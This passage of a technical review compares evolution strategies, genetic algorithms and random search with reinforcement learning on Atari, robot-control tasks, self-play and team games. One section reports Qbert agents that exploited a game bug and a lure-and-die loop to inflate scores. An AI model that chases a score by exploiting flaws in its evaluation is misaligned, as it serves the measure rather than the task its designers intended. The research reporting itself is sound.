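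In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road and scores only when it reaches the far side. A copy whose noise makes it favour moving up will sometimes get across, while an agent that moves up and down at random hardly ever does. In Breakout, each good return of the ball earns a reward a moment later, which suits a method that credits single moves. These differences may favour ES in Freeway and RL in Breakout, but they don't reliably predict which method will do better in other games. Pong demands much the same skill as Breakout, yet ES scored a perfect 21 there and A3C scored 11.4.

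Such and colleagues point out that the ES and A3C scores come from different tests. ES started each test episode from the normal opening, after a random number of idle frames. A3C started from positions sampled from human play, which were not used in its training. A3C probably had the harder test, so some of ES's 23 wins may be due to the starting positions.

Salimans and colleagues also trained A2C, a close relative of A3C, for 320 million frames and tested it in the same way as ES. ES does worse in this fairer comparison. Excluding four games in which it scored around or below zero, ES beat A2C in 17 games, lost in 27 and tied in two.

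The announcement on OpenAI's website said that ES "rivals the performance" of standard RL. The paper said more specifically that ES matched A3C's final performance on most Atari games, using between three and ten times as much data. ES did at least as well as A3C on only 23 of the 51 games, so "most" is accurate only if five more games, in which ES fell short by about a fifth or less, also count as matches, bringing the total to 28. A3C was also a year old by then, and researchers were already improving on DQN and combining the improvements. ES was therefore roughly level with a good method from 2016 when given the same amount of computation and three times the data.

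### Six control tasks

For the simulated robots, Salimans and colleagues ran their own baseline, a well-tuned version of TRPO. ES and TRPO trained the same small networks, with two layers of 64 units. They ran TRPO for five million time steps, then measured how many steps ES needed to reach a quarter of TRPO's progress, half of it, and so on. They averaged the learning curves over six runs.

They also tested a version of TRPO without discounting and with a simple baseline in place of the learned value function. The table gives the number of steps as a multiple of what ordinary TRPO needed, so a figure below 1 means faster learning.

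| Task | ES, to 25% of TRPO's progress | ES, to 100% | Stripped-down TRPO, to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 0.58 | 2.85 |
| Hopper | 0.53 | 6.94 | 4.25 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 0.46 | 1.23 | never |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.28 | 0.88 | 1.92 |
| Swimmer | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Walker2d | 0.41 | 7.88 | 7.75 |

In all six tasks, ES made the first quarter of the progress in fewer steps than TRPO. It then fell far behind on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and Walker2d, a two-legged robot. On Walker2d, it needed about 39 million steps to get as far as TRPO did in five million.

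The last column helps explain why. On Walker2d, the stripped-down TRPO needed almost exactly as many steps as ES. TRPO's advantage there seems to come from discounting and the value function, and putting the noise in the weights instead of the actions apparently did little to increase the number of steps ES needed. One would expect this from the earlier argument about variance.

The column also makes the Swimmer result less impressive. ES learned this task in less than a third of the steps TRPO needed, but the stripped-down TRPO needed only a seventh as many as the full version. Discounting or the value function evidently hurt TRPO on Swimmer, and ES did well partly because it uses neither. HalfCheetah is the best result for ES in the table, since ES clearly beat both versions of TRPO there.

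The comparison was slightly generous to ES, because only ES had the coarser controls described earlier on the hopping and swimming tasks.

### Random networks as a control

Such and colleagues asked whether a method that follows no gradient at all could do as well. Their genetic algorithm worked as follows:

1. Create a population of about 1,000 networks with random weights, and let each play an episode.
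2. Keep the top scorers as parents.
3. Replay the best ten for 30 more episodes each, and carry the one with the highest average into the next generation unchanged.
4. Fill the other places by picking parents at random and adding a little noise to all their weights.

The algorithm did not use crossover, the combining of two parents, so that it would be as simple as possible. The networks had more than four million weights, but the program could store each network in only a few thousand bytes as a list of seeds, one for the starting weights and one for every mutation since.

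Such and colleagues gave the GA a billion frames, the same number as ES, and tested it on 13 games: five in which ES had done well, four in which it had done badly, and four more from the start of the alphabet. As a control, they used random search, which generates random networks for about the same number of frames and keeps the best one. The table shows seven of the games. The DQN scores come from 200 million frames, and the A3C scores come from a four-day run with a billion frames, so the A3C scores differ from the one-day scores above.

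| Game | DQN | A3C | ES | Random search | GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 488 | 969 |
| Skiing | −13,062 | −10,911 | −15,443 | −7,679 | −6,502 |
| Kangaroo | 7,259 | 94 | 11,200 | 1,099 | 3,790 |
| Atlantis | 279,987 | 911,091 | 1,267,410 | 26,371 | 76,273 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,197 | 1,850 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 503 | 798 |

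A3C scored best in four of the 13 games, and DQN, ES and the GA in three each. In pairwise comparisons, the GA beat each of the others in six games. With six times as many frames, it beat A3C and DQN in seven games and ES in eight. Such and colleagues chose its hyperparameters by trying 36 combinations on six of the 13 games, which gave the GA some advantage. It did much worse on the humanoid robot, where it took about 15 times as long as ES to reach a slightly lower score.

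The random search results are more surprising. The best random network beat DQN in three games, ES in three and A3C in six. In Frostbite, the player has to jump between moving ice floes to build an igloo and then go inside. In less than an hour, random search found a network that did all this and scored 3,620. The same network had a median score of 3,170 over 200 different starts, so its success didn't depend on one lucky starting position.

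ES beat A3C in six of the 13 games: Atlantis, Enduro, Frostbite, Gravitar, Kangaroo and Venture. Random search also beat A3C in all of these except Atlantis. Beating A3C in the other five is therefore weak evidence that ES is a good learner, since A3C had hardly learned to play them. ES did score much higher than random networks in some of these games, with ten times their score in Kangaroo, but in Frostbite it scored lower than the best random network.

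Such and colleagues conclude that good policies are surprisingly common among random networks, and that a dense search around the current weights is sometimes better than following a gradient. That is plausible for Frostbite and Skiing. It doesn't hold for Atlantis, Asterix or Seaquest, where one of the three methods that use gradients scored highest, with at least seven times the genetic algorithm's score.

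### A strategy from the 1970s and a bug in Qbert

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, simplified the method differently, by returning to a basic evolution strategy from the 1970s, which they call canonical ES. At each update it makes 798 noisy copies of the network, keeps the best 50, and moves the network's weights by a weighted average of their noise patterns. The copy ranked i counts in proportion to log(50.5) − log(i), so the best one counts for about 8 per cent of the total and the fiftieth for almost nothing. The method has no mirrored pairs, weight decay or separate learning rate, but it keeps virtual batch normalisation and the shared block of noise from the 2017 version.

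"Back to Basics: Benchmarking Canonical Evolution Strategies for Playing Atari" compared canonical ES with a reimplementation of OpenAI's ES on eight games, training three networks per game with each method. The longer of its two training budgets was equivalent to five hours on 800 cores. For each game, the paper ranked each method's three networks by score and compared networks of the same rank. Canonical ES was significantly better in 9 of the 24 pairs and significantly worse in 7.

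Canonical ES and OpenAI's ES are probably about equally good, but the test can't distinguish them well. It compared 30 episodes played by one trained network with 30 played by another, which shows whether those two networks differ but gives little evidence of whether new training runs would produce the same result. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also chose to keep 50 copies after trying six values on the same eight games. In Pong, OpenAI's ES won every test episode 21–0 in all three training runs. Canonical ES did so in only one run, and its networks from the other two averaged 11.2 and −9.8.

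Repeated runs of OpenAI's ES also varied a great deal. Salimans and colleagues reported 147.5 for Qbert in 2017, and the three new runs on a comparable budget scored 8,275, 1,400 and 1,250. The variation wouldn't have changed the count of wins, because in all eight games each new run falls on the same side of A3C's one-day score as the original did.

The most famous result of the study is also from Qbert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour. One network trained by canonical ES learned to lure an enemy to the edge and jump off. The enemy followed and died, which earned enough points for a new life, and the agent kept repeating this. Another network finished the first level and then hopped about apparently at random. For reasons Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain, the game didn't move on to the second level. The cubes started to blink and the score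 climbed to almost a million.

This second network averaged 263,242 points, far above A3C's 13,752. But it triggered the bug in only 8 of 30 test episodes and scored low in the other 22. The mean therefore makes the network seem more reliable than it was, although a median would not have shown that it had found the bug at all.

ES may find such tricks partly because it trains on the real score. RL methods for Atari often clip each reward to between −1 and 1 to keep their updates stable, so a bonus of 500 points counts no more than one of 10. ES ranks whole episodes, so it doesn't need to clip rewards. In Space Invaders, the best network hit the valuable mothership every time it appeared. Differences in score between ES and RL therefore partly reflect the different objectives researchers set for them.

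In other games, ES converged early on a mediocre strategy. In most runs of Enduro, a racing game, the final network kept the car in the middle of the road, accelerated and bounced off other cars. In Breakout, the best network learned to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall and send the ball through it, a trick RL agents are known for. But it averaged only 105.7 points, because it lost almost immediately from some starting positions. Lehman and colleagues had speculated that networks that tolerate changes to their weights might also tolerate noise in the game. Chrabaszcz and colleagues saw no sign of this in their best networks for some games.

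### Robots that need no neural network

The simulated robots needed even smaller policies. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained linear policies, in which the force on each joint is a weighted sum of the robot's sensor readings. The humanoid has 376 readings and 17 controls, so its policy has 6,392 weights, compared with about 167,000 for the network in Lehman and colleagues' experiments.

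Their method, augmented random search (ARS), uses the same mirrored pairs as ES and weights each pair's noise by the plain difference in return. Mania and colleagues made three additions:

- They divided each update by the standard deviation of the returns. As the humanoid improves, some copies walk a long way while others fall over early, so the differences grow. Without the division, steps after 300 updates would have been about a thousand times as large as at the start.
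- They rescaled every sensor reading by its running mean and standard deviation. ARS learned five of the benchmark robots without this, but not the humanoid.
- They ignored the directions in which neither copy did well.

Salimans and colleagues dealt with the changing size of the differences in reward by using ranks and the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step for each weight separately. Mania and colleagues object that both change the direction of the update, which makes it hard to tell what ES is maximising.

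ARS found linear policies for the humanoid with an average score above 11,500, the highest reported at the time. On a machine with 48 CPUs, half of 100 training runs reached the usual standard of 6,000 within 21 minutes. That is about 17 core-hours, compared with 240 for ES in the scaling test. Mania and colleagues also found that ARS needed as little data as several RL methods, or less, based on published figures for those methods.

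The paper on augmented random search (ARS) used only three random seeds to compare how much data the methods needed, as was common, and then argued that such small samples are unreliable. Results for ARS varied widely over 100 seeds, and even a trained policy often did well in some episodes and badly in others. The same doubt applies to the comparison of evolution strategies with TRPO, which used six runs.

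### Strong methods or easy tests?

The robot tests were easier than they looked. Mania and colleagues point out that Rajeswaran and others had already trained linear policies on these tasks with a policy gradient method, so random search is not the only method that can train them. If a weighted sum of sensor readings is enough to make a humanoid walk, training a large network to do it doesn't show that a method can find policies only a large network could represent. However, the experiments do count against an older belief that searching over weights must need far more data than searching over actions.

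ES has mixed results on Atari. In some games, a lucky random network plays better than the RL agents of 2016 did, and several of ES's wins over A3C are in such games. Among the harder games, ES did very poorly in Breakout and Star Gunner but got the best score of any method in Atlantis, with 1.27 million points. Picking the best of many random networks gave only 26,371 points in Atlantis, so ES does learn from pixels with a network of more than a million weights, which many people had doubted. How it ranks against RL depends heavily on which games one picks and how good the RL baseline is.

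### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have had better baselines available but have not always used them well. Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL, ordinary ES and PPO on 16 single-player tasks from five collections, including simulated robots, a survival game, mazes and physics puzzles. Each method trained networks with three layers of 256 units. By their count, EGGROLL did better than ordinary ES on seven tasks, worse on two and about as well on seven. They suggest that ordinary ES has difficulty training networks of this size and that low-rank noise works better for them.

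Another explanation is luck in tuning. For each method and task, Sarkar and colleagues tried 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, judged each by a single training run, and then ran the best one ten more times. The ranges for EGGROLL allow about 62,000 combinations, so 20 tries can easily find good settings for one method and miss them for the other.

Sarkar and colleagues tuned PPO in the same way and divided each result by PPO's return before averaging. They claim that EGGROLL performs no worse than ES, but not that either beats PPO. The choice of tasks also limits what one could conclude, because they left out those that earlier papers had found trivial or impossible for PPO, and an alternative would be most useful on the impossible ones.

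For small control problems, the unchanging tasks in Nisioti and colleagues' study give a more direct answer, and there PPO did better than ES.

In *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining*, Martínez, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked whether ES could at least provide a head start by quickly reaching a modest score, after which an RL method could continue training from its weights. The 2017 results gave the idea some support, since ES had needed fewer steps than TRPO to get a quarter of the way in all six control tasks.

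Starting DQN from weights found by ES worked in only one of the three kinds of game, Flappy Bird, in which the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes. ES alone soon found a stable policy. DQN alone eventually scored higher, but took longer and sometimes collapsed partway through training. When DQN started from the ES weights, it reached a competitive score much faster than from scratch. Martínez and colleagues say that ES does well in simple games with sparse rewards. Their version of Flappy Bird was simple, but its rewards were not sparse, because the bird earned 0.1 for every step it survived.

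In Breakout, ES learned little worth transferring. DQN reached about 30 points from pixels, while ES levelled off near 1.5, about what random moves earn. ES reached about 4 when it was given the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen. Both methods fell well short of older results, which were 551.6 for A3C in 2016 and 9.5 for ES in 2017. The network for pixels followed the standard DQN design, which has no normalisation layers. Salimans and colleagues had often found that every copy of such a network pressed the same button. The result is therefore a warning about using ES without its supporting techniques, and a poor guide to how well ES can do.

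On simulated robots, PPO learned HalfCheetah about 20 times as fast as ES, and ES never reached an intermediate score before PPO did. But PPO didn't learn Hopper or Walker2d at all, while ES solved Hopper and made some progress on Walker2d. TRPO had learned both tasks in five million steps nine years earlier, so PPO probably failed because of how Martínez and colleagues set it up. Their finding that ES is slower but more consistent from run to run rests partly on that weak baseline.

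Starting PPO from the weights ES had found did not make it faster or less sensitive to its hyperparameters. Martínez and colleagues suggest that this is because ES trains only a policy, while PPO also needs a value function. The value function therefore starts from random weights, so PPO at first evaluates the good moves it has inherited with an untrained network, and its first updates may undo much of what ES learned.

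A similar problem could affect DQN, whose outputs are supposed to predict future reward. ES training depends only on which output is largest, so a network it trains may play well even if its outputs are much too large or too small as predictions. This did not matter much in Flappy Bird, perhaps because the game has so few actions that even a rough ordering of them was useful.

### How much play each method needs

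RL's clearest lead is in sample efficiency, which is how much a method can learn from a given amount of play, partly because RL methods do more computation on each frame. Such and colleagues estimated the computation behind their Atari scores, measured in passes through the network. The agents chose a move every four frames, so a billion frames amounts to 250 million decisions. ES used one pass per decision, while DQN used the equivalent of about 25. DQN stores past play and trains on samples from it repeatedly, which is possible because Q-learning can learn from moves that an older policy made. Each score that ES collects applies to one set of weights and loses most of its usefulness once the search has moved on.

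RL researchers have since widened the gap greatly. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat a standard human benchmark in all 57 games of the usual Atari collection, but it needed almost 80 billion frames. Two years later, a successor called MEME did it with 390 million, well under half of the billion that ES had used in 2017 to score 9.5 in Breakout. EfficientZero, a 2021 agent that learns a model of the game and uses it to plan ahead, needed even less data. On 26 games, its median score was above that of human testers after 400,000 frames per game, or about two hours of play. The billion frames ES used are 2,500 times as many, equal to more than six months of play.

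A method's need for more data matters less when frames are easy to generate. Atari emulators and GPU simulators need so little computation per frame that the neural network often accounts for most of the computing, and a method that needs ten times the data may still be practical. On a physical robot that makes 50 decisions a second, the 250 million decisions that ES used for each Atari game would take 58 days nonstop.

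## Training against opponents that also learn

The agents in the tests above did not face opponents that learned. Such opponents are useful because they make the game harder as the agent improves. OpenAI's *Competitive self-play* describes simulated robots that trained against each other with goals as simple as pushing the opponent out of a sumo ring. They learned to tackle, duck and fake, although nobody had designed the games to teach these skills. But much of what an agent learns about its opponent soon goes out of date.

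### What goes out of date

Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2018) point out in *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that Q-learning was designed for a single learner in a world whose rules stay the same. DQN's store of past play is therefore a liability when the opponent changes. Suppose a Pong agent has a shot into the corner that its opponent misses 80 per cent of the time. The opponent then learns to reach the corner and misses only 20 per cent. If nine tenths of the stored examples of this shot date from before the change, the shot wins the point in 74 per cent of the examples DQN trains on. Each example contains only a screen, a move, a reward and the next screen, not the opponent's weights, so the network cannot tell the old opponent from the new one. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues say that extending stored experience to several learners is not trivial.

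PPO avoids this problem by discarding its data after each update, but its value function still lags behind changes in the opponent until further training corrects it.

ES has no stored play or value function, but scoring its copies is difficult. Szubert, Jaśkowski and Krawiec (2013) explain in *On Scalability, Generalization, and Hybridization of Coevolutionary Learning* that a truly objective score would require games against every possible opponent, which would take far too much computation in most games. In coevolution, fitness therefore depends on the opponents an individual happens to meet. A copy that wins 21–10 early in training may be much weaker than one that loses 21–15 later, because the second faced a better opponent.

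Within one update, ES can compare its noisy copies fairly by having them all play the same opponents. A GA is more prone to unfair comparisons because its best individuals survive from one generation to the next, and their old scores may come from games against weak opponents. Those individuals have to play again, against the same opponents as their offspring, before the two can be compared.

### How learners chase each other in circles

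Fair scores do not prevent the cycling described earlier. In rock-paper-scissors, if each new player is the best reply to the one before, the sequence runs rock, paper, scissors, rock. Every player beats its predecessor, so a graph of wins against the latest opponent would show steady success, even though the fourth player is identical to the first.

Small gradient steps lead to the same problem. The arithmetic is short in matching pennies, an even simpler game. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose the first player shows heads with probability ½ + x and the second with probability ½ + y. The first player's expected return is then 4xy and the second's is −4xy. At the Nash equilibrium, x and y are both 0, so each player shows heads half the time.

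The gradient for x is 4y and the gradient for y is −4x. If both players take a step at the same time, the new values are

x + sy and y − sx

where s is four times the learning rate. The squared distance from the equilibrium was x² + y². After the step it is

(x + sy)² + (y − sx)² = (1 + s²)(x² + y²)

which is always larger. The players circle the equilibrium and drift away from it. With s = 0.1, one circle takes about 63 updates. If they start at a distance of 0.1, they complete about five circles before one of them shows the same side every time.

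Replacing the policy gradient with ES does not stop the cycling. If each player adds independent noise to its own number, the average return of the noisy copies is still 4xy, so the average update is the same. The cycling comes from the game and from always training against the latest opponent.

### Playing against the past

The usual remedy is to keep earlier players and train against them too. Researchers in evolutionary computation call such a collection a hall of fame.

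Suppose a hall of fame is used in rock-paper-scissors, so that each new player is the best reply to all the earlier players, weighted equally. If the first player is rock, the next two are paper. Against this pool of one rock and two papers, paper and scissors each win one more game than they lose. If the learner switches moves whenever there is a tie, it adds three scissors, then three rocks, three papers and so on. The numbers of rocks, papers and scissors never differ by more than two, so in a pool of 300 each makes up about a third. Copying the move of a randomly chosen member is then very close to the equilibrium. But the newest player always plays the same move, so it loses every game to the right reply.

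Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, tested several such schemes with PPO on a game of ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors. The agent could see the last three rounds, so it could exploit its opponent's habits. They saved the policy 100 times during training and had every saved policy play every other one.

- **Latest opponent only:** Each policy beat the one just before it, but wins and losses against older and newer policies alternated in a cycle.
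- **All past opponents, drawn at random:** Most policies beat most of their predecessors, and there was no cycle.
- **The more recent half of the past:** Policies did well against this half but lost to those just outside it.
- **All past opponents, with recent ones favoured:** The cycle returned. Hernandez and colleagues had introduced this scheme because drawing at random from a growing pool gives the earliest players the most games, and they suspect that it corrected too far.

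The results come from one training run per scheme, which Hernandez and colleagues describe as representative. They also compared the saved policies as groups, and training against the latest opponent did no worse than the other schemes. This surprised them, but it fits the arithmetic above, because a learner that cycles quickly through rock, paper and scissors produces all the policies needed for a good mixture.

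Training against a large pool of past opponents has drawbacks. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) describes a 1998 experiment in which predator robots chased prey robots and both populations cycled between strategies. Keeping ancestors as opponents reduced the cycling, but the robots then trained increasingly to beat ancestors instead of current rivals. RL has the same problem, since many old opponents are too weak for the agent to learn anything from them. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common solution, prioritised fictitious self-play, which draws on the whole pool but picks the more challenging opponents more often. DeepMind used this method in the league that trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program.

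Pools also help when the players are not neural networks. In Core War, short programs fight for control of a simulated computer's memory. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) uses a language model to evolve programs for this game, with each new program competing against a growing set of earlier ones. It reports that this favours programs that hold up against a wide range of opponents.

### A collapse that the win rate hides

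When two learners train together, the usual measure of progress, their win rate against each other, can fail to show that an agent is getting worse. In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) trained two PPO agents on a game in which players colour the squares of a 10×10 board and can lock squares permanently. After 8,000 episodes, one agent won 73.5 per cent of its games against an opponent that moved at random, but after 12,000 it won only 21.6 per cent. Throughout this decline, each agent won about half its games against the other, because both had changed together.

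The two agents had learned to respond to each other's habits but still had much to learn about the game. Singh describes them as having reached a Nash equilibrium between narrow specialists, which cannot be right if the aim is to win. The game is symmetric and zero-sum, so an equilibrium policy would win at least as often as it lost against any opponent, including a random one.

Replacing the partner with a random player in 20 per cent of episodes raised the average win rate to 77.1 per cent over ten runs. But the test opponent was the same random player that Singh had added to training, so the result does not show how the agents would do against opponents they had not trained against. The evidence for the collapse comes from a single run.

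### Coevolution on eight Atari games

Klijn and Eiben (2021), in *A Coevolutionary Approach to Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied these ideas to large networks that play two-player Atari games. They adapted both the ES of Salimans and colleagues and the GA of Such and colleagues. The ES update formula stays the same, and only the scoring of the noisy copies changes:

1. Take opponents from the hall of fame.
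2. Let each noisy copy play them, and use its result as its fitness.
3. Update the weights as usual.
4. Add a player from this round to the hall of fame.

The GA scores its individuals in the same way, and the champion of each generation joins the hall.

Coevolutionary ES and the coevolutionary GA were compared with Ape-X DQN, a version of DQN in which many workers play in parallel. All agents were scored against an opponent that pressed buttons at random. Coevolutionary ES scored higher than Ape-X DQN in three of eight games, and the coevolutionary GA did so in four. In Boxing, where players score by landing punches and 100 points is a knockout, Ape-X DQN scored 80.0, while the two coevolved players scored 0.7 and 1.0, barely better than random play.

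Boxing suits RL well. In *Multiplayer Support for the Arcade Learning Environment*, Black, Terry and Santos (2020) grouped it with fast games in which even random play earns frequent rewards, and rewards soon follow the actions that earn them. Their agent learned to back away when its opponent punched and to push the opponent against the wall so that it could not dodge.

Klijn and Eiben took the Ape-X DQN scores from Black and colleagues' earlier work instead of running the method themselves, which makes the count of three and four wins hard to interpret. Coevolution had 200 million frames per game, compared with 80 million for Ape-X DQN. But if Ape-X DQN did as much computation per decision as Such and colleagues estimated for DQN, it used about ten times as much in total as ES.

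A more serious problem is that Black and colleagues trained their RL agent only against its own latest version. In the experiment, therefore, evolution has a hall of fame and RL does not. Any advantage for coevolution could come from the hall of fame, which RL can use just as well. In two mixed-motive games, Joust and Wizard of Wor, the RL agent was significantly worse than a random player, so beating it would take very little skill. Black and colleagues expected that many of these games would need a league of opponents.

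Scores against a random player also don't show who would win if the trained players met. In Tennis, the RL agent moved to the best spot for returning a basic serve and stayed there. That can be enough against an opponent pressing buttons at random, but a competent opponent would aim elsewhere.

### Games in which nobody moves

Coevolution can also end in a stalemate in which neither player acts. In a zero-sum game, a 0–0 draw is better than a loss. Early in training, a copy that tries to play may do so badly and lose more points than a copy that does nothing, so selection favours inactivity. Once most of the hall of fame consists of inactive players, nearly every copy draws 0–0 and the scores no longer give ES a direction, as in the button game when no copy presses.

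The rules of some games make stalling easy. In Tennis, for example, the match does not begin if the player who should serve never does. Black and colleagues changed the rewards in Tennis, Double Dunk, Othello and Video Checkers so that a player who stalls for several hundred frames loses. With this penalty, a copy that does something scores better than one that does nothing, so ES again has a difference in scores to learn from.

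### Does a hall of fame lead to real progress?

In *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025) distinguish local progress, which is improvement against current opponents, from historical progress against past opponents and global progress against opponents in general. A rock-paper-scissors player that always counters its opponent's latest move can make local progress indefinitely without making historical or global progress. To estimate global progress, Nolfi and Pagliuca test players against unfamiliar opponents from separate training runs.

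*Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) found no global progress when predators and prey evolved by the plain method. With two improved methods, global progress continued for between 80,000 and 120,000 generations.

Nolfi and Pagliuca used the ES of Salimans and colleagues to train simulated robots on the same kind of task. The predator's score is higher the sooner it touches the prey, and the prey's score is 1 minus the predator's. At each update they made 40 noisy copies of a robot and let each copy play ten episodes, one against each of ten opponents. They compared four ways of choosing the opponents:

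- **Archive** stores the best copy from every generation and draws opponents from the whole store at random. This is a plain hall of fame.
- **Maxsolve\*** limits the store to 25,000 players and discards those that do no better than another member against opponents from any period.
- **Archive\*** runs ten populations side by side that share one store, which makes the opponents more varied.
- **Generalist** has no store. It keeps 80 predators and 80 prey, trains a few of them against ten strong opponents, and then tests the results against all 80. A trained robot replaces one of the worst only if it beats it in this wider test.

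Each method had ten runs, with a budget of 75 billion steps per run. The table gives the average scores when the best robots from all 40 runs competed against each other.

| Method | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

All four methods made global progress in the long run, but only Generalist improved in every phase of training. With the others, including the plain hall of fame, the robots sometimes got worse for a while. The learning method was the same ES throughout, so the choice of opponents alone doubled the predators' average score.

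Even the best robots had weaknesses. One Generalist predator caught most prey, but when a certain prey moved back and forth in front of it, the predator spun in place and failed to catch it.

### Is evolution better at coping with change?

Klijn and Eiben suggest that evolution handles changing opponents better than RL does. Their experiment cannot show this, because only the evolutionary methods had a hall of fame.

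Nolfi and Pagliuca suggest that their ES may preserve skills that worked against earlier opponents because it uses the Adam optimiser, which mixes earlier gradients into each update. But Singh and Hernandez and colleagues also used Adam with PPO, so this does not give ES an advantage over RL. A better argument for ES is that Nisioti and colleagues found it forgot less than PPO when tasks alternated. An agent that forgets less should still know how to counter an opponent's old strategies. However, those tasks changed on a fixed schedule, whereas a learning opponent changes in whatever way hurts the agent most.

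The evidence from board games is more direct, but it is older and involves much smaller players. Blondie24, the evolved checkers program, came from a single population. Dharna, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula*, explain that evolution changed only the weights of a network with a fixed structure, and that each network's fitness was its result against others from the current population. Blondie24 learned to play competitively without an expert to learn from, as Tesauro's backgammon program had done with RL.

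Comparing the two methods requires the same game and the same kind of player. Runarsson and Lucas (2005) compared them this way for Go on small boards in *Coevolution versus self-play temporal difference learning for acquiring position evaluation*. Their players judged a position by adding up a weight for each piece based on where it stood, and differed only in how they learned the weights. Some learned by coevolution with an evolution strategy. Others used temporal difference learning, a gradient-based RL method in which a player plays against itself and, after each move, shifts its estimate for the previous position towards its estimate for the new one.

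A year later, Lucas and Runarsson (2006) repeated the comparison for Othello in *Temporal Difference Learning Versus Co-Evolution for Acquiring Othello Position Evaluation*. They found that temporal difference learning was much faster, but that well-tuned coevolution could reach better strategies. Coevolution did well only if the parent's weights moved part of the way towards those of a successful child instead of jumping to them. These partial steps resemble the small averaged steps of ES, and they make sense when a few games are a noisy test of which player is better.

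Szubert and colleagues added a third kind of method for Othello, a hybrid in which members of a coevolving population also learn from individual moves by temporal difference learning. They judged positions with tables of values for small patterns of squares. The ranking of the methods depended on the test:

- Evolution produced the best results against a fixed, hand-designed opponent.
- The hybrid did best against a range of opponents that it had not met before, and it also beat the top players from an online Othello league.

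The hybrid also gained from larger tables. Selection scores a player only as a whole, while temporal difference learning can correct each table entry after every move, which matters more as the number of entries grows. In small-board Go, Krawiec, Jaśkowski and Szubert found that the same hybrid, with an archive of past players added, did best of all the methods they tested (*Evolving small-board Go players using coevolutionary temporal difference learning with archives*).

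These results do not favour evolution in general. In Othello, RL learned faster, coevolution alone could finish ahead with careful tuning, and combining the two generalised best. The result against the hand-designed opponent is also a reason for caution about Klijn and Eiben's test, since methods can rank differently against a single fixed opponent than against a varied field.

Other comparisons are too uneven to be useful. In *An Efficient Application of Neuroevolution for Competitive Multiagent Learning*, Menon and Menon (2021) evolved players in about 20,000 time steps for a version of Pong with a paddle on each of the four sides. They compare this with the 10 million steps that RL methods needed in other people's experiments. But those RL agents learned from pixels, while the evolved networks received the distances between paddle and ball as two numbers. The paddles were also hardly opponents,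 because each earned its fitness by hitting the ball and staying in play.

In the more recent experiments, Nolfi and Pagliuca compared only versions of ES, and Singh compared only versions of PPO. A fair test of the conjecture would train ES and PPO players with the same pool of past opponents and the same training budget, then have them play each other and opponents from separate runs.

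## Training teams that share one reward

Agents on the same team also change the game for each other as they learn, but they are all rewarded for the same outcome. The main difficulty is credit assignment, or working out how much each agent contributed to the shared reward. If eleven footballers receive one reward for winning, each player's update depends on what the other ten did. Crediting one stroke in a long Pong match was a similar problem, but here the irrelevant events come from teammates as well as from other moments in the game.

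### Noise from teammates

Suppose 101 agents each make one decision in the button game, and the team's reward is the number of agents that press. Each agent has its own weight and presses with probability 0.5. With the average return as a baseline, an agent playing alone always gets a policy gradient estimate of 0.25. With 100 teammates, the average estimate is still 0.25, but each teammate's random choice adds or subtracts 0.25. The standard deviation of this noise is 2.5, ten times the signal.

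ES has the same problem because it changes all the agents' weights at once. If the agents follow the deterministic rule with σ = 0.5, a mirrored pair gives each agent an average estimate of 0.798, as before. The noise from teammates now has a standard deviation of 10, about 12.5 times the signal. In both methods, the variance due to teammates is proportional to their number, so doubling the number of teammates roughly doubles the number of episodes needed to average out the noise.

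The noise stops growing relative to the signal if all the agents use the same weights, because a change that makes one agent press makes all of them press, and the signal grows with the team. The standard deviation of the policy gradient estimate stays at about 1.4 times the signal, however large the team. Many teams therefore share a network, usually one that takes the agent's identity number as an input so that agents can still behave differently. Sharing helps less when the agents need to learn different roles.

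### Critics that see the whole team

RL can reduce this noise with a better critic, the value function that judges an agent's actions. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, compared two kinds. One gives the value of the whole team's joint action. The other gives the value of one agent's action, averaged over what its teammates might do. If both are exact, the first adds variance of at most

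(n − 1) × A²B²/(1 − γ²)

where n is the number of agents, A is the largest difference one agent's action can make to the expected return, B is the greatest length of ∇log π, and γ is the discount factor. In the button game, A and B are both 0.5 and there is only one step, so γ can be 0. For 101 agents the bound is 6.25, exactly the variance found above.

A critic that sees everyone therefore does not remove the noise by itself. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, introduced a method, COMA, that compares the value of the joint action with the average value if only this agent had chosen differently:

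advantage of agent i = Q(s, all actions) − Σ π(a|agent i's history) × Q(s, all actions with i's replaced by a)

The sum runs over the actions agent i could have taken. If 61 agents press, including agent i, the joint action is worth 61. Agent i presses half the time, so the baseline is 60.5 and the agent's advantage is 0.5. The other 60 presses cancel, and the estimate is again exactly 0.25. Kuba and colleagues proved that with this baseline the bound on the extra variance no longer depends on the number of agents.

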